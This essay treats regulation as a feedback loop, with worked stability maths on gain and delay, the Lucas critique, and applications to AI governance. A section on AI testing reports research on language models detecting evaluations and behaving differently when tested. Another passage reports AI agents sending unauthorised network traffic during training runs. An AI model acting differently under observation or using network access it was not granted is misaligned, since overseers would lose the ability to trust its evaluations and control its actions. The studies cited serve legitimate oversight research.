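# Feedback and stability in regulating systems that adapt to the rules imposed on them

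## Regulation as a feedback loop, and what changes when the regulated learn

Regulators try to steer how firms or people behave by setting and enforcing requirements. They seldom know in advance how demanding a requirement has to be, so they measure the result and adjust. A tax authority that finds a lot of under-reported income audits more returns, and a central bank that finds inflation above its target raises interest rates. This process is a feedback loop, in which the result of one action influences the choice of the next. Control theory, a branch of applied mathematics and engineering, gives exact conditions under which such a loop settles at its target, swings around it or moves further and further away from it.

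Economists took an early interest in control theory. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) describes a 1949 demonstration at the London School of Economics of a seven-foot hydraulic model of a national economy. Its principal designer, A. W. H. Phillips, had been an electrical engineer before turning to economics. Coloured water represented money, and cranks and cams represented interest rates and taxes. The design assumed that money circulates according to definite laws, as water does. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas challenged that assumption, arguing that people adjust their behaviour once they understand a policy, which can invalidate the model behind it. Enthusiasm for control theory in economics faded afterwards, although the disagreement was never fully resolved.

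### The loop and its parts

Engineers divide a feedback loop into four elements: a sensor that measures the output, a comparator that subtracts the desired value from it, a controller that turns the difference into a command, and an actuator that carries out the command (IEEE reference page, *Feedback control*).

A tax authority has counterparts for all of them. The outcome it cares about is the share of returns that under-report income. It estimates that share by auditing a sample and compares the result with a target. The difference is the error. It then changes its strictness, meaning how demanding the rule is at a given time, for instance by raising the number of audits per hundred returns. Taxpayers respond, the share changes, and the next round begins. The taxpayers are the regulated system, which is the general term for the firms, people or AI developers whose behaviour the regulator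 wants to change. The rule is the regulator's stated way of setting its requirements, including how they change when the measurements change, so a speed limit that nobody ever revises is only part of a rule.

Legal scholars divide regulation into much the same parts. Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, follows the regulation scholars Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin in finding three components in any system of control: a standard, a way of monitoring behaviour, and a way of bringing behaviour back into line with the standard. He adds that different institutions often handle these components, which the engineering diagram leaves out. In most OECD countries, legislatures write the standards, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies does the monitoring, and only the courts can impose formal sanctions. The United States is unusual in often giving all three jobs to a single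 agency. Monitoring is also incomplete in practice, and enforcers often negotiate where the statute provides for a penalty. Dividing the work can increase the lag between a change in behaviour and the regulator's resulting change in strictness, which makes over-correction more likely.

A household thermostat uses the same feedback loop with far less trouble. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the furnace when the room is too cold. IEEE's *Cybernetics* uses the term negative feedback for any arrangement that shrinks such a difference. The room loses heat at a rate that depends on its insulation and the weather. It has no stake in the result and learns nothing from being heated. As American Scientist puts it, "a machine never tries to second-guess or outwit the controller". Taxpayers, who do have a stake, compare notes, hire advisers, remember which deductions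 were accepted last year and read the authority's announcements.

Engineers can handle equipment that changes over time with adaptive control, which IEEE also describes. The controller keeps updating its own settings as the equipment's behaviour drifts. This suits a furnace that changes with age, but it was not designed for regulated parties who gain from misleading the regulator.

### A model small enough to work by hand

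Let x be the violation rate, s the strictness of the rule, and

x = a − bs.

Here a is the violation rate with no enforcement, and b, the response, is how much the violation rate changes when strictness rises by one unit. The error e is x minus the regulator's target rate. Each period the regulator adds K times the error to strictness, where K is the gain.

One round of this works out as follows. Strictness goes from s to s + Ke, so the violation rate goes from a − bs to a − bs − bKe, which is x − bKe. Subtracting the target from both sides gives

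new error = (1 − bK) × old error.

The product bK is the loop gain, written g. It combines how strongly the regulator responds to an error with how much the regulated system changes as a result. After n rounds, the error is the starting error times (1 − g) to the power n, so g alone determines how the error grows or shrinks from its starting value.

Suppose that 20 percent of returns under-report income when there are no audits, and that each extra audit per hundred returns lowers that share by two percentage points. The authority wants 10 percent and adds 0.4 audits per hundred returns for every point of error. Then b = 2, K = 0.4 and g = 0.8, so each round leaves a fifth of the previous error.

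| Round | Audits per 100 returns (s) | Violation rate (x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20% | 10 points |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 2 points |
| 2 | 4.8 | 10.4% | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 4.96 | 10.08% | 0.08 points |

The error dies out when 1 − g is between −1 and 1, which means g is between 0 and 2. If g is below 1, the error shrinks without changing sign, and if g is exactly 1, a single round removes it. If g is between 1 and 2, the regulator overshoots every time, but by less each round. With g = 1.6, an error of 10 points becomes −6, then 3.6, then about −2.2. At g = 2, an error of 10 points alternates between 10 and −10 forever. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. With g = 2.4, an error of one point becomes −1.4, then nearly 2. These limits hold for a regulator that sees the result of one change before it makes the next.

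The quantity a has dropped out of the error equation, so the authority does not need to know how much cheating there would be without audits. If a recession raises that level, the same procedure brings the violation rate back down. This ability, the main attraction of feedback, comes from adding each correction to the strictness already in place, which engineers call integral control. A regulator that instead set strictness at 0.4 times the current error would settle at a violation rate of about 15.6 percent in this example, because strictness would fall as the error shrank.

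The regulator doesn't need an exact figure for b either. Industrial engineers met this problem in factories that adjust a machine between production runs. *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller* (Ingolfsson and Sachs, 1993) showed that a simple condition on the weight given to new results and the estimated response is enough for stability. EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, a running average that favours recent results. Wang and He, two chemical engineers, credit the method's wide use in semiconductor manufacturing partly to that stability.

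In the audit example, a regulator that wants to remove 80 percent of the error each round sets K to 0.8 divided by its estimate of b. The true loop gain is then 0.8 times the ratio of the real response to the estimated one. The loop overshoots once the real response is more than 1.25 times the estimate, but it still settles as long as the real response is less than 2.5 times the estimate. That margin is generous for a machine, but it is less clear whether it is generous for a population that is changing how it responds.

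An equilibrium is a state in which neither the rule nor the behaviour tends to change. In the example, it lies at five audits per hundred returns, where the violation rate is 10 percent and the authority keeps the number of audits the same. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Convergence is the approach of rule and behaviour to an equilibrium over repeated rounds. The equilibrium at five audits exists whatever the gain, but with g = 2.4 it is unstable, and the loop moves away from it after the slightest disturbance.

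### What adaptation takes away

The tidy result depends on four assumptions, and people who adapt can break any of them.

The response b has to stay the same. If taxpayers find cheaper ways to hide income, an extra audit may deter fewer of them, and b might fall from 2 to 0.5. With K unchanged, g falls to 0.2, and three rounds reduce an error of 10 points to about 5 instead of almost nothing. If the response instead grew several times stronger, the system would oscillate.

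The model also assumes that behaviour depends only on the current rule. The equation x = a − bs has no term for a taxpayer's past experience or expectations. If either affects behaviour, violation rates can differ for the same number of audits, and multiplying the current error by 1 − g no longer predicts the next one.

The measurement also has to be accurate, because the loop brings the measured error to zero, whatever the true error is. If taxpayers learn to hide three percentage points of violations from auditors, the authority will settle at a recorded rate of 10 percent when the true rate is 13 percent. Measurements may miss the target even without deceit. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019), which discusses regulation as a control system, points out that the quantities such systems observe are often proxies that only partly match the real targets.

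Finally, the boundary of what the regulator covers has to stay fixed. Many rules contain a threshold at which a requirement starts or stops applying, and a business can sometimes reorganise itself to stay on the side where it is exempt. The violation rate inside the boundary then falls while the conduct continues outside it.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, similarly criticises AI regulation that sorts systems into classes of risk. He argues that such schemes assume linear causes, stable boundaries and predictable responses, whereas developers learn, reorganise and move the harm to where monitoring is weaker. He concludes that better risk models cannot fix this approach, and that governments should treat regulation as an intervention to be monitored and revised rather than as control. The white paper describes plausible mechanisms but does not measure any of them, and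 its premises do not fully support its conclusion, because a rule can still work when people adapt to it.

An American Scientist article replies to Lucas that in every closed loop the controller changes the thing it controls, which changes the controller in turn, and that the loop converges on a definite state if the stability criteria hold. The article adds that game theory generally finds a fixed point in a contest between a regulator and the regulated. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing its strategy further. The reply is sound but limited, because a fixed point may be unstable, as the audit example with too high a gain shows. The argument therefore depends mostly on the stability criteria, and whether they hold depends on how the people in the loop adapt.

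### Four kinds of agent

A fixed agent behaves the same way whatever the rule. An employee whose employer reports all her income to the tax authority, for example, may file the same return at any audit rate. For a population of such people, b is zero and strictness has no effect on the outcome. A reactive agent responds only to the latest signal, like a shopkeeper who checks this year's audit rate before deciding how much cash to declare. The equation x = a − bs describes reactive agents and, in a sense, the heated room.

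Learning agents respond to accumulated experience. The shopkeeper now remembers which entries drew questions in earlier years, and copies a neighbour whose return was accepted. Anticipating agents respond to what they expect the regulator to do next. A company that expects heavier audits, for example, may make a doubtful transaction earlier than planned. Real populations are mixed, and even a single firm may learn about audits by trial and error while its lawyers study the next bill.

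*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates a regulatory feedback loop with eighty firms that learn. The firms chose among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to open violation, and repeated whatever had proved profitable, sometimes imitating one another. Under a precise, machine-readable rule that never changed, about 41 percent ended up just inside the legal limit. When the regulator revised the limit and the audit rate in response to harm or crowding near the line, that share was almost unchanged, at 40.9 percent, and an index of consumer harm fell only from 0.202 to 0.194. A regulator that itself learned by trial and error reduced the index to 0.183 but changed its rule far more. He chose all the costs and payoffs himself and fitted none of them to a real industry, so the simulation shows that revising a rule can fail to move learning firms away from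 the legal limit, but not how often this happens.

Anticipation may be less common than the theory suggests. American Scientist cites work by the economist Ray Fair, who tested versions of an empirical model of the US economy in which people looked ahead to future policy. His results suggested that they seldom did so. That evidence concerns a whole economy, though, and most people have far less reason to study the central bank than a few large firms have to study the one specialised regulator they face.

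### Why AI is a hard case

AI developers are such firms. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew by an average factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. In the small model, this corresponds to a starting level a that keeps rising. If a rises by d every round, the error settles at d/g instead of dying out. With g = 0.8 and a rise of four points a round, the regulator remains five points above target, even though it responds correctly to every measurement.

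K is also hard to determine. Kolt and colleagues compared how four prominent AI frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, provide for their own revision. All four could change, but none specified what information would prompt a change. For example, the AI Act has a procedure for adding uses to its list of high-risk systems, but it is unclear what evidence would trigger it. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every contingency also have limits. But the omission means that nobody, inside or outside the regulator, can work out the loop gain.

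Developers also usually know more than the regulator. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical paper, treats the short run as a period in which regulators learn substantially less than firms. For a regulator who keeps learning but is unsure what else the firm knows, it recommends hard quotas that tighten or loosen as her beliefs change. This supports using adjustable rules, and it makes the quality of the regulator's information even more important.

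Testing AI models presents a difficulty that auditing tax returns does not, because a model may react to the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had twelve language models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest. The benchmark does not measure whether a model acts differently when it detects a test.

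The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, by contrast, reports that models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which also notes that the researchers had matched test cases to real ones only approximately. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a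 frontier model because it so often remarked that it was being tested.

A regulator could correct for a constant measurement error by shifting its target by the same amount. But the error in testing AI models may not be constant. OpenAI warns that test environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

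## Delay and over-correction

The tax authority in the worked example could use any loop gain below 2 because it saw the result of each change before it made the next. Few regulators see results that soon. An audit can take a year to close, and the authority needs more time to compile the results. Taxpayers may have changed their behaviour by then, in which case the authority corrects an error that no longer exists. American Scientist compares this to a shower in which the hot water takes a few seconds to arrive. The bather turns the valve, feels no change and turns it further. The water then comes out far too hot, and the bather turns the valve back too far.

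### How late information lowers the limit

Suppose the authority works from figures that are d periods old. It still adds K times the error to strictness, but it uses the error from d periods ago, so

next error = present error − g × (error d periods ago).

With d = 0 this is the earlier equation. The delay has the same effect wherever it occurs. Old figures, a slow committee and taxpayers who take a year to react all add to the same d.

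Take a lag of one period and write e(t) for the error in round t. Then e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1). To find out how such a sequence behaves, try a solution in which each error is z times the one before. Substituting it gives

z² − z + g = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2.

If g is no more than 1/4, both values of z lie between 0 and 1, and a long-standing error shrinks without changing sign. If g is above 1/4, the square root is of a negative number, so the two values of z are complex numbers of equal size and the error swings around zero. Their product is g, so each has size √g, and the swing changes by a factor of √g every round. It dies out only if g is below 1, which is half the limit without the one-period lag.

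With a lag of two periods, the equation becomes z³ − z² + g = 0, and the stability limit on the gain g falls to (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For any lag d, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which gives about 0.445 for three periods and 0.15 for ten. The largest gain that avoids overshoot falls faster at first, from 1 with no lag to 0.25 with a lag of one period and 4/27, or about 0.15, with two.

The next table starts from a violation rate that has been 11 percent for several rounds, one percentage point above target. The loop gain is 0.8 in every column.

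| Round | Error, no lag | Error, lag of one period | Error, lag of two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.08 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.12 |

With no lag, the error is nearly gone after three rounds. With one period of lag, it swings back and forth about every six rounds and shrinks by roughly a tenth each round, so it takes about twenty rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. With two periods of lag, the swings grow by about 8 percent a round until something outside the equation stops them, such as the violation rate reaching zero. Negative errors are also wasteful, because the authority then audits more people than its target requires.

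The lag also reduces the regulator's margin for error in estimating b. If the regulator aims for a loop gain of 0.8, one period of lag cuts that margin from a factor of 2.5 to 1.25. With two periods, the loop is unstable even if the estimate is exactly right.

Some regulators adjust their requirements so often that it is simpler to treat the correction as continuous. Let g now be the fraction of the error that the loop corrects per year, and let the lag be τ years. The rate of change of the error at time t is then −g times the error at time t − τ. A solution of the form e^(λt) must satisfy λ = −g·e^(−λτ). At the edge of stability the error neither grows nor shrinks, so λ is a purely imaginary number iω. This requires cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = g, and the smallest lag that meets both conditions gives

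gτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

Below that value the error dies out, and above it the error swings more and more widely. At exactly that value, each full cycle lasts four times the lag, so every correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

To avoid overshoot as well, the equation needs a solution in which the error decays steadily at some rate μ. This requires g = μ·e^(−μτ), whose right-hand side is at most 1/(eτ) (e ≈ 2.718), so gτ can be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. With a lag of six months, a regulator can correct at a rate of up to 0.74 a year without overshooting. With a lag of two years, the limit falls to 0.18 a year. The loop still settles at rates up to about four times these limits, but it oscillates before settling.

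### Phillips and the shape of the lag

Phillips, who designed the hydraulic model of the economy, studied this problem in two papers, published in 1954 and 1957. He modeled an economy in which the government responds to the gap between actual and desired output with the three kinds of correction that engineers use.

Proportional correction, which depends only on the present error, leaves part of that error in place, as the audit example showed. Integral correction, which the tax authority uses, removes the remainder but tends to overshoot. American Scientist gives the example of a cruise control set to 60 that cannot hold its speed uphill and makes up for it by doing 80 on the way down. Derivative correction depends on how fast the error is changing. An error of four points calls for less strictness if it was six points last year than if it was two, and accounting for this damps the swings.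 But a regulator with old figures knows only the old trend, which may have reversed. Random measurement errors also affect a year-on-year change more than a level, because the change combines the errors of two measurements.

The 1957 paper dealt with the time-form of lags, which is how an effect is spread over time after a policy changes. In the audit example, suppose half of the taxpayers' response comes at once and the other half two periods later. The average lag is one period, the same as when everybody responds after exactly one period. But the equation is now e(t+1) = e(t) − (g/2)·e(t) − (g/2)·e(t−2), which is stable for any g below 2 instead of only below 1, because the first half of the response has already reduced the error by the time the second half acts. A population that responds all at once is therefore harder to regulate than one that responds at different times, and a regulator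 that knows only the average lag can't tell how strongly it can safely respond.

### Friedman's condition

Phillips's method requires a model of the whole loop. The economist Milton Friedman found a simpler test that needs only two variances and a correlation. It appears in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (Friedman, 1966), a reprint of an essay from his 1953 collection.

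Let X be national income as it would fluctuate without the policy, and let Z be the amount that the policy adds or subtracts. Actual income is X + Z. If σ stands for standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between X and Z, then

variance of income = σX² + σZ² + 2ρσXσZ.

The policy reduces fluctuations only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which requires ρ to be below −σZ/(2σX). If the policy's effects vary as much as the economy itself, ρ must be below −0.5. With a correlation of −0.3, such a policy would usually push in the right direction but still increase the variance by 40 percent.

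The condition also implies that a policy should be smaller when its timing is worse. For a given correlation ρ, the best policy has effects whose standard deviation is −ρ times that of the economy's fluctuations, and it removes a share ρ² of their variance. With a correlation of −0.5, a policy half as large as the fluctuations removes a quarter of their variance, while one as large as the fluctuations removes none.

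Lag is one cause of bad timing. Suppose income without policy would follow a regular six-year wave, and the policy's effect is a mirror image of that wave but arrives late. The correlation between the two is −1 with no delay and rises to −0.5 when the delay reaches one year, a sixth of the cycle. If the policy's effect is as large as the wave, a delay of more than a year makes income fluctuate more than it would without the policy. A policy half as large still helps with a delay of up to about fifteen months. After eighteen months, a quarter of the cycle, no policy of this kind helps at any size.

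The formula is arithmetic, so disputes about it concern the correlation in a real economy. Nobody can observe what income would have been without the policy. The formula also treats X as unaffected by the policy, so it leaves out firms and households that change their plans because they know the government will intervene.

In the 1970s, British economists argued about fine-tuning, which *The Debate on Fine-Tuning*, by Budd, defines as frequent discretionary adjustments to policy. The United Kingdom had five major fiscal packages between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975. David Laidler, a monetarist economist, told a parliamentary committee that monetary changes act with "long and difficult-to-predict time lags" and concluded that nobody could fine-tune the economy year by year. Wynne Godley and his colleagues in Cambridge reached the same conclusion for a different reason. They estimated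 that private spending follows private income closely, mostly adjusting within two years, and argued that government policy had been the main destabilising force.

Budd objects that Godley's equation leaves out changes in firms' stocks of goods, which are among the most volatile parts of spending, so the equation does not show that the economy is stable. He adds that even a stable economy may return to equilibrium very slowly, and that intervention could then be worthwhile despite its errors. This is a fair point against a general ban on intervention, but it gives little support to five packages in two years. A government that acts again before its last change has taken effect risks over-correcting, like the bather in the shower.

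The American evidence is also divided. American Scientist reports that Athanasios Orphanides, then at the Federal Reserve, believed overaggressive corrections contributed to the stagflation of the 1970s, while Ben Bernanke believed the Federal Reserve's timidity was partly to blame for the length and severity of the 1930s depression. Both can be right, since a gain can be too high in one decade and too low in another. As far as the magazine's writer knew in 2009, nobody routinely calculated how close the policies of major economies came to instability.

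### Delay with different kinds of agent

In all these models the population responds in one fixed way. Itkin (2026) varies the response in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, which begins with a single equation and then simulates agents that ignore the regulator, react to it or learn from it.

The equation is a replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads when it pays better than the alternative. Let x be the share of agents who behave in a way that an institution wants to suppress. They gain an advantage a over those who conform, and they pay a cost C if the institution punishes them. (The letter a meant something else in the audit example.) The institution punishes with a probability p that depends on the share it observed Δ units of time ago:

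rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [a − C·p(x(t − Δ))].

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when almost everybody behaves the same way. The probability p follows an S-shaped curve, p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))). It is low when violations are rare, reaches one half at x = c and rises towards 1 above that. A larger k makes the institution switch more abruptly from tolerance to punishment.

The system is in equilibrium when the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage, so p = a/C. Without delay this equilibrium is always stable. To find out what delay does, Itkin considers a small deviation from equilibrium. The equation then reduces to the continuous model above, with C·x(1 − x) times the slope of the punishment curve in the place of g. The limit of π/2 carries over, and the critical delay is

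Δc = π / [2·k·a·x(1 − x)·(1 − a/C)],

where x is the equilibrium share.

Itkin's worked case has a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and c = 0.72. Equilibrium requires a punishment probability of 2/7, or about 0.29, which occurs when about 63 percent of agents violate the rules. The gain is then 10 × 2 × 0.234 × 0.714, or about 3.3, and the critical delay is π/2 divided by the gain, or about 0.47. Halving k to 5 lowers the equilibrium violation rate to about 54 percent and raises the critical delay to about 0.88, so a gentler institution can remain stable with almost twice the delay. By the 1/e rule, the institution with k = 10 starts to overshoot at a delay of only 0.11.

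Itkin proves that, for this family of punishment curves, the swings settle into a regular cycle once the delay exceeds the critical value. The size of the cycle grows gradually from zero as the delay increases past that value, so a regulator just beyond it would see small, persistent fluctuations that are easy to mistake for noise.

The simulation has 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each step an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. More radical behaviour brings a higher reward but a larger penalty if the institution punishes it. The institution sets the probability of punishment from an alarm signal, an average of how radical the agents were some steps earlier. Fixed agents choose at random with unchanging probabilities. Reactive agents have no memory and choose by comparing the latest alarm with a threshold. Learning agents use Q-learning, in which each agent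 keeps a table of how well each action has been rewarded in each situation and updates it with experience.

Itkin ran every combination 50 times for 500 steps. He labelled a run "runaway" if the share of radical agents went above 40 percent at any time in the second half.

| Delay (steps) | Runaway, fixed agents | Runaway, reactive agents | Runaway, learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
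| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Fixed agents stay stable at any delay because their loop gain is zero. Reactive agents respond most abruptly to added delay, with 90 percent of runs stable at two steps and 62 percent runaway at three. When the alarm is low, these agents all turn radical at once, and the punishment arrives some steps later. They then all retreat, the alarm falls, and the cycle begins again.

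Learning agents see the same outdated alarm, but they remember earlier punishments. Each new experience moves an agent's estimate only a tenth of the way towards the value implied by that experience, so a brief lull does not make everyone switch. This averaging reduces how much behaviour changes within one lag, which lowers the effective loop gain. Itkin concludes that the instability comes from reacting to delayed signals, and that learning partly protects against it.

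The second half of that conclusion needs qualifying, because learning in this model makes a population less sensitive to delay without making it steadier overall. With no delay, every run with reactive agents was stable, but only about 42 percent of the runs with learning agents were, and most of the rest oscillated. The size of the learning agents' advantage under delay also depends on how strongly the reactive agents respond, and Itkin tested only one reactive rule.

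Two further experiments varied the institution. At a delay of 15 steps, a steeper punishment curve raised the share of runaway runs among learning agents from 16 percent at k = 3 to 64 percent at k = 40. When the regulator itself learned how hard to punish, runaway runs fell from 32 to 20 percent, but oscillating runs rose from 32 to 40 percent. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway runs could be due to chance.

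This is a toy model by one independent researcher, who calls his equation "a caricature, not a forecast". He did not fit it to data, and a simulation step does not correspond to any particular number of weeks or months. The word "runaway" overstates what happened. It means a bounded swing that crossed a threshold, and the average share of radical agents in the second half of those runs never exceeded 30 percent. The results also depend on the threshold. At a delay of 20 steps, the share of runaway runs among reactive agents falls from 100 percent to 64 percent when the threshold rises from 30 percent to 50 percent. The order of the three types stayed the same at every threshold he tried and in a denser network. Itkin also cites a 2012 result by Iijima in which a class of delayed models remains stable whatever the delay, so the danger depends on how people respond as well as on how late the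 regulator is.

### How long AI rules take

Applying any of this to AI requires measuring the lag. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) suggests how, with definitions that were written for robots but apply more widely. Observational lag is the time until a technology's effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a change in an enforceable obligation or the opening of a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as substantive responses. Distributive lag lasts until help reaches the workers or regions affected. The observational and institutional lags together make up the regulator's part of d. Liu warns that short lags can mislead, because a regulator may respond quickly to what it sees while seeing only a small part of what firms do.

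The European Union's AI Act is the longest documented case. The last two dates in the table reflect a 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it | 38 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices apply | 45 |
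| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Most other provisions apply, and the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

For general-purpose models, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better point from which to measure the delay than the date of the proposal, which is arbitrary. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for these models, and the release made their importance obvious. The duties applied 32 months after the release, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months.

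AI capabilities changed quickly over the same years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth in a correction. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter success rate of 80 percent. The growth in training computing power that Kolt and colleagues reported amounts to a doubling every five to six months.

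At METR's long-run rate, task length doubled nearly ten times between the Commission's proposal and August 2026, and nearly seven times between the release of ChatGPT and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. If the trend continues, the sixteen-month postponement for high-risk uses allows time for two or three more doublings at the long-run rate, or about four at the recent rate.

These figures do not show that the Act will over-correct. The stability limit applies to the lag multiplied by the gain. The gain depends on how much developers change when rules tighten and how much the Union tightens its rules when it finds a problem, and a doubling time measures neither. Longer tasks also do not necessarily mean more harm or more violations. The lag in the model is the time needed to revise a rule, which can be shorter than the years it took to write the Act. For example, the Commission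 proposed the postponements in November 2025, and they took effect the following July. Companies may also change their behaviour before a duty applies, which shortens the effective lag.

A lag also limits how closely a regulator can follow a moving target. In the earlier example, violations rose by four points a round and the regulator stayed five points above target. That error is the rise divided by the gain g, and the formula still holds with a lag as long as the loop is stable, but a longer lag forces the regulator to use a smaller gain. With a lag of two periods, the gain must stay below 0.618, so the error is at least 6.5 points. If the regulator also wants to avoid overshoot, the gain can be no more than 4/27, and the error is at least 27 points. In the continuous version, a regulator that never overshoots stays behind by at least 2.7 times the amount the system drifts during one lag.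 For a technology that moves as fast as AI, delay may therefore be more likely to leave the regulator behind than to cause violent swings.

Some of the delay arises before legislation begins. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's training runs and tests, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The lag was about two months, even though the company had full access to its own records.

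The same paper proposes that AI laboratories publish two durations for every new generation of models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that it specified in advance. Each laboratory would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

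If each generation of models is one round of the feedback loop, the time to check a model divided by the time to build it is roughly the part of the delay d that comes from checking, counted in rounds. If a review takes twice as long as building a model, its findings arrive two generations late. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this comparison a warning indicator and reject any fixed threshold, since a thorough review has no natural reason to be shorter than training. The stability formulas support this position, because the safe lag depends on a loop gain that nobody has measured. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect laboratories to manipulate both figures as soon as they matter, for instance by starting the building clock late. They therefore want an outside supervisor to time both stages and keep the raw logs and timestamps.

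## How a rule changes the behaviour it was based on

A regulator that wants a safe loop gain needs to estimate the response b, and past records are the obvious source. If violations fell by half a percentage point each time a tax authority audited one more return per hundred, the authority would estimate b as 0.5. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas explained why such an estimate can fail as soon as the authority acts on it. The taxpayers in those records were responding to audits under the old rule. A new rule changes what they expect of future audits, which can change how they respond to an audit today.

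### The Lucas critique

Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Each model predicted the economy's next state from its present state, the government's policy settings, chance events and fixed numbers that described behaviour, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated these numbers from past data, then fed alternative policies into the model and compared the results.

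Lucas objected that the numbers in econometric models summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A household that receives a pay rise, for example, will spend more of it if it expects the rise to last. Expectations depend in turn on how the government sets its policy. A new policy rule therefore changes both the policy settings people face and how they respond to any given setting. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

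Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this gave no information about what people would do under a different policy. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, which works for the next few quarters as long as policy stays much the same. Lucas also argued that some behaviour changes immediately after a policy change, whereas some economists had hoped it would change slowly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, households cut their spending by less than their income falls, so the share of income they spend rises at once.

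His most concrete example is an investment tax credit, which lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Two other economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated the effect of such credits by treating every change as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now instead of later. In Lucas's model, the extra capital that firms want when the credit comes into force is proportional to

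1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d).

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. q is the chance of a credit next year if there is none this year, and p is the chance that an existing credit continues. The term 1 + r is the value of the credit a year later, with interest. The other term reflects the resale value of the equipment remaining by then, which is lower if buyers can get a credit on new machines. Lucas set r at 0.14 and d at 0.15.

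| What firms expect | q | p | Value of the formula | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credit stays once it is introduced | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| On average, five years without it and then one year with it | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | 4.5 times |
| A credit every other year | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | 6.9 times |

The same credit can have several times the estimated effect if firms expect it to end soon. This multiple assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected more realistic delays to make it somewhat smaller. A regulator that aimed for a loop gain of 0.8 but faced a response 4.5 times its estimate would have a gain of 3.6, above the stability limit of 2.

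A change of policy can also weaken the response it was based on. The Phillips curve is the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model of it, a supplier sees the price of her product rise but cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She has reason to produce more only in the first case. Because she cannot tell which it is, she attributes part of any unexpected rise to her own market. This share equals the variance of prices between markets divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the share is half. If a new policy triples the variance of the general price level, the share falls to a quarter and her response halves. A steady rise in inflation that everyone expects has no effect on output, even if inflation and output always rose together in the past.

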